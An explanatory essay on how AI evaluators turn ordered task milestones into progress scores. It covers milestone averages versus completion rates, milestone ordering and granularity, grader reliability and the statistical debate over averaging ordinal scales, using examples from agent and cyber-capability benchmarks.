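# Turning ordered capability milestones into numeric progress scores in AI evaluation

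## Milestones, runs and ordered scales

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps" of a simulated attack on a company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Many AI evaluations now report results like this. An evaluator divides a long task into ordered stages, has a model attempt the task several times, records how far each attempt got, and reduces those records to one number, the milestone score.

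An average of "22 out of 32" means that ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total. The same post reports that Mythos Preview finished the whole task in 3 of its 10 attempts, which account for 96 of those steps. The other seven attempts averaged a bit under 18 steps each, which suggests that a typical attempt did not stall around step 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished the task and averaged 16 steps. The two models' averages therefore differ by six steps, but their unfinished attempts differ by only about two. The average also doesn't show whether step 23 is harder than step 5, or whether a model that completes 22 steps is close to completing all 32.

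### Why evaluators record milestones

The simpler practice is to record only whether the system succeeded. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that success scores allow reproducible comparison but give little information about partial progress. It lists several benchmarks for agents (language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) whose designers therefore added a second measure. AgentBoard has hand-written subgoals and a progress rate alongside its success rate, and WebCanvas gives points for key states an agent reaches while using a website.

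Pass/fail scoring becomes less informative when hardly any system finishes the task. In an example from *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one agent completes 8 of 10 subtasks of a two-hour task, another completes 1 of 10, and both score zero. On very long tasks, every model may score near zero, and then a pass/fail benchmark cannot rank them.

Scores of zero across all runs of a task are common, but they are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested coding agents built on a small model, and the baseline agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. A system that succeeds once in ten tries has a 0.9⁸ (about 43%) chance of failing eight times in a row, so eight failures are not enough to distinguish it from a system that never succeeds. Adding milestones doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In 93% of the unsolved runs on the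 experimenters' workstation, the agent submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) that failed the tests. A milestone such as "submitted a patch" would give nearly all of those failures the same credit.

Pass/fail and partial scores can differ widely on long office tasks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its predecessor used pass/fail scoring on tasks of around two minutes. The designers judged that too coarse for the longer tasks, because an agent that did nothing useful would get the same score as one that did most of the work but missed a final verification, so they wrote about 27 checkpoints per task. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. On the longest workflows, completion fell toward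 zero while partial scores stayed high. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which presents a web-research benchmark, also calls success rate alone "too coarse" for tasks this hard.

Evaluators have also used milestones to estimate the probability of a success they have never seen. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines work from 2024 by Phuong and colleagues, who started an agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone and then calculated the chance that one complete attempt would succeed. On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the method gave an upper bound on that chance of less than one in 2,700. The same kind of calculation applied to ten failures at the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above about 28%. The tighter bound assumes that the prepared states resemble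 the ones an agent would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues (2024) reported that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents succeed from start to finish.

Counting milestones helps little once systems finish every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models solved a harder simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Pass/fail is enough to separate the new models from the old one there, and a stage count can't separate the two new models from each other because both always reach the end.

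### Milestones and capability levels

The term "ordered stage" can refer to two different things. One is a milestone inside a task, which an evaluator observes. For example, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests agents on security puzzles and breaks each puzzle into a series of yes/no checkpoints taken from a published solution. A grader marks each checkpoint from the log of the agent's actions, and the score is the number passed. A second person with the same log can check the marking.

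A capability level is an expert judgement of what AI systems can do in general. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has five-level scales for nine domains, such as language and vision. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* orders the levels by difficulty and relies on expert judgement where tests are missing. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed the state of the art as of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain. Experts judge that systems have reached a level, whereas a grader can watch an agent pass a checkpoint. Levels and milestones are both hard to average, mostly because their order doesn't determine how far apart they are.

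### The basic terms

A *milestone* is a defined, checkable stage. A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task; other writers call it a trial, attempt or epoch. The *stage reached* is the number of the highest milestone a run attained, or 0 if it attained none, so a run on a task with six milestones gets a whole number from 0 to 6.

The furthest stage reached is a meaningful measure only if the milestones form a sequence. Each puzzle in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* has a single solution path, so the number of checkpoints passed and the furthest checkpoint passed should normally agree. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of the computer against all the checkpoints, in no fixed order, to allow different routes to a correct result. A run therefore has a count of checkpoints met but no furthest stage.

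Given the stages reached in a set of runs, evaluators can compute several summaries:

- The *milestone average* is the mean stage reached: add up the stages and divide by the number of runs. Every milestone counts as one.
- The *median* is the stage in the middle when the runs stand in order from worst to best. With an even number of runs there are two in the middle, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them.
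- The *completion rate* is the share of runs that reached the last milestone. It is the old pass/fail score.
- The *proportion reaching a stage* is the share of runs that got to that stage or further. For the last stage it equals the completion rate.

*Partial credit* is any score for a run that reached some milestones but not all. The milestone average gives partial credit, but the completion rate does not.

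Each of these figures depends on a *budget*, the limit on tokens, time, money or actions that a run may use, so two averages from different budgets are not directly comparable. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes.) In the test that opened this section, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate set of shorter tasks, on which the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. The institute acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

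Sources use the same terms differently, which can mislead readers. A "step" in AISI's network test is a milestone, but a "step" in the 500-step budget of *OSWorld 2.0* is a single action by the agent. "Checkpoint" usually means a milestone, but in AISI's second post it means a saved version of a model. The institute reports there that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step task in 6 of 10 attempts.

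### Ordinal and interval scales

The usual vocabulary for ordered labels comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales into four types by how freely the numerals can be changed. On a *nominal* scale the numerals are only names, like the numbers on football shirts, and can be swapped as long as different things keep different names. On an *ordinal* scale they give only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally good, and 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 2, 30. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal numerical differences mean equal differences in the thing measured. The only changes allowed have the form x′ = ax + b (with a positive), such as the conversion from Celsius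 to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful. Stevens then asked which statistics remain valid under the permitted changes. The median suits ordinal data because the run at the median stays there under any renumbering that keeps the order. The mean requires an interval scale, because stretching one gap can move it relative to the runs around it. David Hand restates the principle in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) with the example of inches and centimetres. Both are legitimate ways to number a length, so a statistic should not depend on which one the researcher picked.

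Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than his reputation suggests. He conceded that the practice had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the gaps between successive stages are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his whole scheme of scale types since it appeared. Velleman and Wilkinson, for example, object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use the scheme to choose statistics ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis.

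Whether it is valid to average milestone scores depends on what they are supposed to measure. Stevens put counting, as with eggs or pennies, foremost among the ratio scales, so an average of 22 steps is valid as a statement that ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total. The ordinal problem arises when a reader treats the 22 as an amount of capability or a share of the difficulty overcome. Each step would then have to represent the same amount of capability or difficulty, and usually no one has shown that it does.

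### Two invented models

To illustrate the consequences, suppose a task has six milestones and two models each attempt it ten times under the same budget.

| | Stage reached in each of ten runs | Milestone average | Median | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 | 2.9 | 2 | 3 of 10 |

Over ten runs, Model A's stages add up to 34 and Model B's to 29, so their averages are 3.4 and 2.9. When each model's runs are ranked by stage, the fifth and sixth are at the same stage, so the median can be found without interpolating. This helps because Stevens held that interpolating between ordinal categories is not strictly proper either.

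A has the higher milestone average and median, but B has the higher completion rate, since A completed no runs. An evaluator who published only the average would name a different winner from one who published only the completion rate, even if both did the arithmetic correctly on the same twenty runs.

The figures also differ in how well they describe the runs behind them. A's average of 3.4 is close to the result of every A run. B's average of 2.9 suggests a model that usually gets to about stage 3, but every B run either stopped before stage 3 or finished at stage 6. B did stop at stage 2, its median, but the median doesn't reflect how far the three finished runs got. It would still be 2 if they had ended at stage 3.

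Two measures from a real benchmark can also rank models differently, though less dramatically. *Bank-World* (2026) tests models on banking tasks and reports both a mean reward, which includes partial credit, and the share of attempts that met every requirement. On its 25 multi-turn tasks, with eight attempts at each and Claude Opus as the judge, Gemini had the higher mean reward (0.571 against 0.566 for Opus), but Opus met every requirement more often. The multi-turn differences were inconclusive once the analysis allowed for uncertainty, and Opus led on both measures when Sol was the judge.

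## Choosing the milestones and recording what each run reached

The stage numbers for Models A and B were given, but in a real evaluation someone has to decide what the milestones are, how they depend on each other, and what evidence is enough to mark one as met. Each decision can change a model's average, and some can change which model ranks first, even when the runs stay the same.

### Sequences, sets and graphs

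Milestones can form a single sequence if the task has one route through it, or a set in any order if its parts don't depend on each other. *OSWorld 2.0* treats its checkpoints as a set. Milestones can also form a graph in which some are prerequisites for others, since many tasks have both ordered and independent parts. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on long smartphone tasks and sorted the milestones into ordered and unordered groups. An agent has to check a schedule before it can notify someone about it, but it can filter products by price and by brand in either order.

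A graph can represent both cases. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) sets a few pass/fail criteria for each of 300 tasks on imitation versions of familiar web services, and one criterion can be a prerequisite for another. If a run fails a criterion, every criterion that depends on it also counts as failed, even if the agent met it. The partial score is S = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n, where n is the number of criteria and each b is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A task counts as a success only when S = 1. Because the dependency rule applies only after a criterion has failed, it never changes the success rate, but it can lower the partial score a lot.

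One of the benchmark's tasks has four criteria:

1. The agent viewed the history of a team chat.
2. It typed the required name for a new file.
3. The file states that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday.
4. A file with the required name exists.

Suppose an agent learns about the meeting from a notification and never opens the chat history. It meets every criterion except the first. Its score then depends on which dependencies the evaluator drew (the ones below are invented):

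| Dependencies | Criteria credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 |
| Criterion 3 depends on criterion 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.50 |
| Each criterion depends on the one before | None | 0 |

The rule usefully withholds credit from an agent that gets the right answer without doing the work, but it also withholds credit from an agent that found another legitimate route. It blocks guesses only if the check on the prerequisite is strict. In one published example, the grader accepted that an agent had watched a video because the agent had clicked on it and it was playing. When Kerboua and colleagues removed the tools for reading audio and video, Gemini 3.1 Pro still passed every criterion on one of 23 tasks that required seeing a video's content, which they attributed to a correct guess.

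Small differences in partial score deserve little weight for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 62.3% of the WebArena-Pro tasks and Kimi 3.1 Pro completed 60.7%, each running inside a coding agent, but Kimi had the higher partial score (73.8 against 73.5). Over 300 tasks, the 0.3-point gap in partial score equals the credit for about one task, and drawing a few dependencies differently could reverse it.

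### Testing whether milestones are cumulative

Saying that a run "reached stage 4" suggests that it also passed stages 1, 2 and 3. In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed a way to test this, originally for attitude questionnaires. Items are *cumulative* if everyone who passes a harder one also passes all the easier ones, so you can tell from the total score exactly which items a person passed. Six milestones allow 64 patterns of passes and fails, but only seven are cumulative: none passed, only the first, the first two, and so on up to all six.

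To run the test, the evaluator writes each run as a row of ones and zeros, with the milestones in order. For each row, the evaluator finds the nearest cumulative pattern and counts the entries that differ from it. These are the errors. Guttman's *coefficient of reproducibility* is

1 − (total errors) / (runs × milestones),

and he came to treat 0.90 as the usual minimum.

Suppose one of Model B's three finished runs had skipped milestone 3, so its row was 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and every other run by Models A and B was cumulative. The twenty runs would then contain one error in 120 entries, for a coefficient of 0.99. High coefficients are easier to get than they seem, though, because guessing the more common result for each milestone would be right on 96 of the 120 entries, or 0.80. A coefficient of 0.90 would be only halfway between that baseline and a perfect 1.

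The test also requires a separate mark for every milestone. In AndroidLens, the language model GPT-4o judges a run from its screenshots, in blocks of about ten actions. It looks for ordered milestones one at a time, moving to the next only after finding the current one. If an agent skips the second milestone, the judge keeps searching for it until the screenshots run out, and the agent gets the same record as one that stopped after the first. This method makes every record cumulative, whatever the agent did. WebArena-Pro's dependency rule has a similar effect if the evaluator keeps only the adjusted marks. It is safer to store the raw mark for every milestone and apply any rule afterwards.

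There are at least three ways to score Model B's irregular run. It could get 6 for its highest milestone, 5 for the number of milestones it passed, or 2 for the number it passed before the gap. B's average over ten runs would then be 2.9, 2.8 or 2.5, respectively.

The right choice depends on why the gap is there. If the grader overlooked the milestone, the evaluator should correct the mark. If the agent took a different route, the milestone wasn't necessary, and the evaluator can remove it or write a second sequence for that route. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* recommends separate sequences, although no such case appeared in its manual grading. If the agent got past the gap by guessing, there is a decent argument for stopping the score at 2. Evaluators who settle the rule before seeing the runs avoid the suspicion that they chose it to favour a particular agent.

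### How finely to divide the task

Milestones have no natural size. "Log in and open the report" could be one milestone or four, so an average that weights every milestone equally will depend on how the task is divided.

A third invented model, Model C, reaches stage 2 in four of its ten runs and stage 3 in the other six, for an average of 2.6. The evaluator could split one of the six stages into three smaller ones. If every run that passed the old stage passes all three parts and the other runs pass none, each run that passed gains two points and the rest gain nothing.

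| | Average, six stages | Average after splitting stage 2 | Average after splitting stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Model C | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The models' runs are the same in all three columns. Stage 2 is easy enough that all of A's and C's runs pass it, as do seven of B's. Splitting it raises all three averages and moves C ahead of B. Only B's three finished runs pass stage 5, which is hard, and splitting that stage puts B ahead of A.

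Dividing by the number of milestones doesn't remove the problem. Model A's average is 57% of the maximum with the original six stages, 68% when the easy stage is split into three, and 43% when the hard stage is split into three instead. Dividing also leaves the order of the models in each column unchanged.

Evaluators often divide a task into milestones using whatever material they have. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* bases its checkpoints on players' published writeups of their own solutions, and acknowledges that a writeup may omit steps or merge several actions into one. The agents it tested made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, so a writeup with more detail about the early steps would probably have raised every model's score.

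Easy early milestones can add a lot to a progress score even when an agent completes no tasks. Cao and colleagues ran eight agents on 110 of their tasks on real phones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed none of the tasks but reached 30% of the milestones on average. The best agent reached 50% on average and completed 13% of the tasks.

Dividing tasks too coarsely is also a problem, because partial scoring may then fail to separate unsuccessful runs. In a sample of 50 tasks that people labelled, WebArena-Pro had about 2.6 criteria per task, compared with about 27 in *OSWorld 2.0*. Five coding agents failed a total of 633 WebArena-Pro runs, and 258 of those runs earned no credit.

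Some benchmark designers follow explicit rules for dividing tasks into milestones. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MINEEXPLORER*, built tasks for agents in the video game Minecraft by chaining together small "atomic" tasks, with one milestone for each. Preparing a tool that the agent will need counts as a hidden prerequisite, but walking to a visible target doesn't. The AndroidLens annotators split tasks at points where they could verify a result, and chose evidence that later changes to the screen were unlikely to affect. Rules like these make the division more consistent from task to task, but the milestones can still differ in difficulty.

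### Peak progress or final state

Some milestones are events that can't be undone, such as reading a message, while others are states that can be lost. For example, an agent can save a correct file and later overwrite it. The evaluator therefore has to choose whether to record the most progress a run ever made or the progress that remained when it ended.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, score the peak. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of video game, and the game keeps running while the model decides what to do. A run's score is

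q = 100 × min(p/R, 1),

where p is the peak progress in that run and R is a fixed target for the game, such as 3,200 pixels travelled in Mario or 85 pieces of food in Snake. Crashing afterwards doesn't lower p. This makes sense for games that often end in a crash, where the final state would tell the evaluator very little. A score of 100 means that the run reached the target, which may fall short of winning the game.

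*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores progress on 165 browser tasks in a way that lets it fall as well as rise. Annotators split each task into subgoals and marked, after every action, which ones the evidence supported. Current progress P(t) is the share of subgoals verified after action t. It drops when an agent leaves a correct page or overwrites a valid entry. The annotators also recorded the highest value so far, to identify runs that completed the task and then spoiled it.

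In GPT-5.5's best-scoring setting, 40 failed runs used all 25 actions and left enough evidence to analyse. Their peak progress averaged 56%. Eight peaked at 80% or more, but none reached 100%, so no agent in these runs completed the task and then spoiled it. The count excludes failures that ended before the action limit, and some of those could have been spoiled completions.

Whether runs are scored by their peak stage or their final stage can change which model ranks higher. Suppose the four Model A runs that peaked at stage 4 had each fallen back to stage 1 by the end. A's peak average would still be 3.4, but its final average would be 2.2, below B's 2.9 if B's runs all ended at their peak stages.

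Peak progress is the better measure of what a system can do, such as whether it can reach a dangerous stage at all, while final state better shows whether users end up with what they asked for. Peak progress can only stay level or rise as a run gets longer, which makes an equal budget important. Success at the end can also fall. After human correction, one version of the GPT-5.5 agent completed 58 of the 165 tasks with a limit of 15 actions and 57 with a limit of 25. With one run per task, a difference of one task is not meaningful, but the higher limit brought no visible gain.

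An evaluator can also mix the two without stating it. AndroidLens instructs GPT-4o to judge each block of screenshots by its final state. But once GPT-4o has credited a milestone, it doesn't check that milestone again, so an agent that undoes its work a few blocks later keeps the credit.

### Who decides that a milestone was met

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* used both people and language models as graders. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten security puzzles, and ten models attempted each puzzle three times, with at most 60 actions per run. An agent reaches a checkpoint by obtaining a result, such as recovering a particular file, whichever tool it uses.

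Four human raters first marked 60 run logs, with two raters on each log. Early on, a single log often took several hours, and later it took under one. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters here because the agents failed most checkpoints, and two raters who usually mark "fail" will often agree by accident. If each rater passed 20% of the checkpoints at random, they would agree 68% of the time. The DeepRed raters averaged a kappa of 0.78, which at that pass rate would mean agreeing on about 93% of the marks. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for the whole panel, was 0.82.

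The automated judge works in two stages because the raw logs are often too long to grade directly. One language model summarises the log, and another marks the checkpoints from the summary. The researchers tried three summarisers with four judges and compared each combination with the human marks. Summaries by Gemini 3 Flash, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed best with the human marks, with a kappa of 0.72. This is close to the agreement between the human raters, but it would probably be slightly lower on new logs because this pair was chosen as the best of twelve.

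The summaries were the weak point. As a judge, Grok 4.1 Fast had a kappa of 0.71 when it worked from Gemini's summaries but −0.33, worse than chance, when it worked from its own. All four judges had a kappa below zero on Grok's summaries. An evaluator who tested the judge only on good summaries would have missed this problem.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the highest average on the benchmark, completing 35% of checkpoints. MiniMax-M1 came next with 22%, and the weakest model completed 5%. The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so a more expensive model might have scored higher. In preliminary testing, no agent completed any of the ten puzzles. The main results list average checkpoint completion but not the number of completed puzzles, so it is unclear whether any of the 300 runs finished.

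Graders can also be more reliable on some systems' runs than on others. Kerboua and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time overall, but 96.9% on runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.1% on runs by Gemma4 31B. These figures are raw agreement, so they aren't comparable with a kappa. If the extra errors on Gemma's runs mostly raise or mostly lower its scores, they will bias the comparison between the two models, and a percentage of agreement doesn't show the direction. Statistical models of judge severity can correct for some of this bias.

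For many WebArena-Pro criteria, a run that fails the automatic check gets a second check, which matches patterns in its actions, and if it fails that too, a third by the language model. Passing any one of the three is enough. This lets runs get credit for correct solutions that the designers didn't foresee. Because any pass is final, the later checks can correct a mistaken fail but not a mistaken pass.

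Where the environment is software, a program can often check milestones directly. The rules in MineExplorer check the state of the game, such as whether the agent holds a certain item or has entered a certain area. Ju and colleagues compared these automatic results with people's five-point ratings of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that failed every milestone averaged below 3. The researchers conclude that the milestones are a reliable proxy for human judgement.

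That conclusion seems a bit strong. The averages show that the two measures move together, but not how often a rule was wrong about a particular milestone. The raters also compared their marks with the automatic ones before giving the overall rating, so that rating wasn't independent. Other evaluators may find the results of the task screening more useful. Language models had written the tasks and the rules, and human reviewers rejected 226 of the 1,039 tasks for a faulty rule, a faulty dependency graph or a poor scene. They rejected about a third of the tasks with four milestones.

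A program can also be too strict. Gan and colleagues reviewed the runs that WebArena-Lite's automatic evaluator had marked as failed in four GPT-5.5 settings, and found 47 that had completed the task. The evaluator had missed between 15% and 25% of the true successes in each setting, often because it rejected a correct answer for its format. The reviewers relied on the state of the website and on screenshots, and used the agent's own notes only to find where evidence might be. Those notes were sometimes wrong, putting progress at 100% in seven of 102 failed runs. Because the reviewers looked only at runs marked as failed, their corrections could only raise the scores, and any run wrongly marked as a success stayed in the count.

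## What an average of stages assumes, and how to choose weights

The simplest way to turn the graders' marks into a score is the milestone average, which counts every stage equally. This equal weighting is an assumption about the task, and the ranking of Models A and B depends on it.

### The average as a sum of proportions

A stage number is itself a count. A run that reached stage 4 of 6 gets one point for each of the first four stages and none for the last two, so its stage is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. In general, if S is the stage that a run reached and K is the number of milestones,

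S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K,

where rₖ is 1 if the run got to stage k or further, and 0 if it didn't. Now average both sides over all the runs. The left side becomes the milestone average. On the right, the average of rₖ is the proportion of runs reaching stage k, or pₖ for short. Therefore

milestone average = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K.

| Proportion reaching stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
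| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows where A's lead comes from. A gains 1.1 on B across stages 2, 3 and 4, mostly because all of A's runs reached stage 3 and only three of B's did. B recovers 0.6 across the last two stages.

Each proportion has a weight of one in the sum. If one more run in ten gets past an easy first stage and then stops, the average rises by 0.1. It also rises by 0.1 if one run in ten that used to stop at stage 5 now finishes the task. An evaluator worried about a dangerous capability would probably care much more about the second change.

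### Weighted scores

An evaluator can replace the ones with other weights. Let wₖ be the credit for getting from stage k − 1 to stage k. A run that stops at stage 3 then scores w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and the same argument as before gives

average score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K.

Suppose a skilled person needs 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 4 hours for the six stages, and the evaluator uses those hours as weights. A run that stops at stage 3 scores 2 hours and a finished run scores 12. The averages are:

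- Model A: 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + (2 × 0.4) = 2.8 hours
- Model B: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) + (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) × 0.3 = 4.15 hours

B now leads by a wide margin, on the same twenty runs.

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes the units but not the ranking, so only the ratios between weights matter. If the first four stages each have a weight of one, B overtakes A when each of the last two has a weight above about 1.83. An evaluator who thinks each of the last two stages is worth twice as much as an earlier one should therefore rank B first.

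The completion rate is also a weighted average of stages, with all the weight on the last one. Splitting a stage also changes the weights. Cutting a stage into three parts has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3, if every run passes either all three parts or none. This is why splitting stage 5 put B ahead of A in the previous section.

### When every weighting gives the same answer

Some comparisons between models don't depend on the weights. A scoring is *increasing* if every weight is above zero, so that a run that gets further always scores more. Model X's average is at least as high as Model Y's under every increasing scoring if and only if the proportion of runs reaching each stage is at least as high for X as for Y. Statisticians and economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

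1. Subtract Y's average score from X's. The result is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_Kd_K, where dₖ is X's proportion reaching stage k minus Y's.
2. If no dₖ is negative, every term is zero or more, because every weight is positive. X's average is then at least as high as Y's, whichever weights the evaluator picked.
3. Now suppose that Y is ahead at some stage j, by an amount g. Give stage j a weight of M and every other stage a weight of 1. The other K − 1 terms can add at most K − 1 to X's side, since two proportions can't differ by more than 1. The total is therefore at most (K − 1) − Mg, which is negative once M is larger than (K − 1)/g. So at least one increasing scoring puts Y ahead.

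Model C from the previous section got as far as stage 2 in four runs and stage 3 in six, so the proportions of its runs reaching each stage are 1, 1, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. A's proportion is at least as high at every stage, so A beats C under every increasing scoring, however the stages are split. C is ahead of B at stages 2 and 3 but behind at stages 4 to 6, so their order depends on the scoring, and splitting stage 2 was enough to reverse it.

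A and B also cross. A is ahead up to stage 4 and B is ahead after it, so ranking them requires a judgment about how much the later stages are worth.

Using the median still involves a judgement about what matters. No increasing scoring can change which model has the higher median, but A ranks higher because the median doesn't reflect how far B's three finished runs got.

### The dispute over averaging ordinal data

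In these terms, Stevens's objection to averaging ordinal data is that the average gives every gap a weight of one without evidence for it. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) states his principle as a requirement that a conclusion should hold under every renumbering the scale allows. Its example is squaring the scores on a mathematics test, which keeps their order. Squaring the stages of Models A and B gives averages of 11.8 and 12.7, which puts B ahead.

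The principle still allows an evaluator to compare A with C by their averages, because every increasing renumbering of the stages gives the same winner. It rules out using the average to rank A above B, as well as most statements about how large a lead is.

The best-known attack on the principle is a two-page story, Frederic Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician works out that all the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3. That gap is ten times what chance would typically produce:

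(54.3 − 50.3) / (16.0 / √1600) = 10.

A general inequality puts the probability of a gap this large below one in a hundred, whatever the distribution of the numbers. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only labels, so nobody may average them. The statistician replies that this doesn't affect the calculation. He is right that the arithmetic of random sampling works for any set of numbers, and he learns from it that someone has probably tampered with the machine.

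Zand Scholten and Borsboom answer that the story isn't a counterexample. The numbers only label the players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. For that purpose the numbers measure the machine's bias, and the two psychologists argue that this measurement is on an interval scale.

This seems right. If a significance test on the stage numbers shows a large difference between two models, their runs probably didn't come from the same process, no matter how unequal the stages are. The test doesn't establish which model is more capable, because that can still depend on the weights.

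According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, other defenders of averaging argued that using the forbidden statistics does little harm in practice because they usually agree with the permitted ones. Researchers on both sides of the debate have since tested this empirical claim.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles that mentioned Likert items (ratings such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the gaps between adjacent ratings as equal. They showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed effects.

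It is easy to construct the same errors with milestones. Suppose that the human hours above are the right measure of progress.

- *A false alarm.* One model always stops at stage 4, which is worth 4 hours. Another reaches stage 5, worth 8 hours, in half of its runs and gets nowhere in the rest. Both average 4 hours, but their milestone averages are 4 and 2.5.
- *A missed effect.* One model always stops at stage 3, worth 2 hours. Another finishes the 12-hour task in half of its runs and gets nowhere in the rest. Both have a milestone average of 3, but they average 2 and 6 hours.
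- *A reversed effect.* Model A leads Model B in stages and trails it in hours.

More runs wouldn't help with any of these. In the false alarm, they would only make the evaluator more confident of a difference that isn't there.

Economists have had a similar argument about happiness surveys, which Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) recount in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) worked out when stretching parts of a happiness scale can reverse the sign of a result, and showed that this happens with real data. Bond and Lang (2019) went further and argued that some such stretching can reverse virtually any finding from these scales.

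Kaiser and Lepinteur respond by asking how much the scale must be stretched to reverse a result. They measure how uneven the gaps between neighbouring categories are with a number C, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale, as in a completion rate.

To find out which values of C are realistic, the researchers asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then placed the eleven possible answers along a line to show how far apart they had considered them to be when answering. The average C was about 0.15 to 0.20. Several other methods mostly gave somewhat smaller values.

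They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers, which contained 28,522 estimates. For about 60% of the estimates, some increasing rescaling could reverse the sign. With C no higher than the realistic range, the share fell to about 25%. Realistic rescalings reversed almost none of the main estimates that had been statistically significant at the 5% level. But the relative sizes of effects were much less stable than their signs. For example, the estimated harm of unemployment relative to a loss of income varied a lot even under realistic spacing.

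Their method also applies to A and B. The least uneven spacing that makes the two models tie gives the six stages weights of about 1.06, 0.85, 0.58, 0.99, 1.26 and 1.26. This spacing has a C of about 0.11, which is below the realistic range for survey answers, so A's lead is fragile even by this lenient standard. The lead is also smaller than its standard error with ten runs each, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found such results easiest to reverse.

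Milestones may be worse than survey answers in this respect. About 36% of the survey respondents said they meant the answers to be equally spaced, and it is easy to read a scale from 0 to 10 that way. Evaluators usually put milestones where they can verify something, which has little to do with equal spacing. The invented human hours have a C of 0.34, and they don't look unusual for a task whose last stages are long.

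Bond and Lang also worried that people who give the same answer may still differ. Similarly, when two runs stop at stage 3, one may have been about to reach stage 4 while the other was stuck. The dominance result doesn't account for such differences because it uses only the recorded stages. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the problem was minor for life satisfaction, since a continuous scale gave nearly the same results as one with separate categories. This may not hold for a task with only a few, widely spaced milestones.

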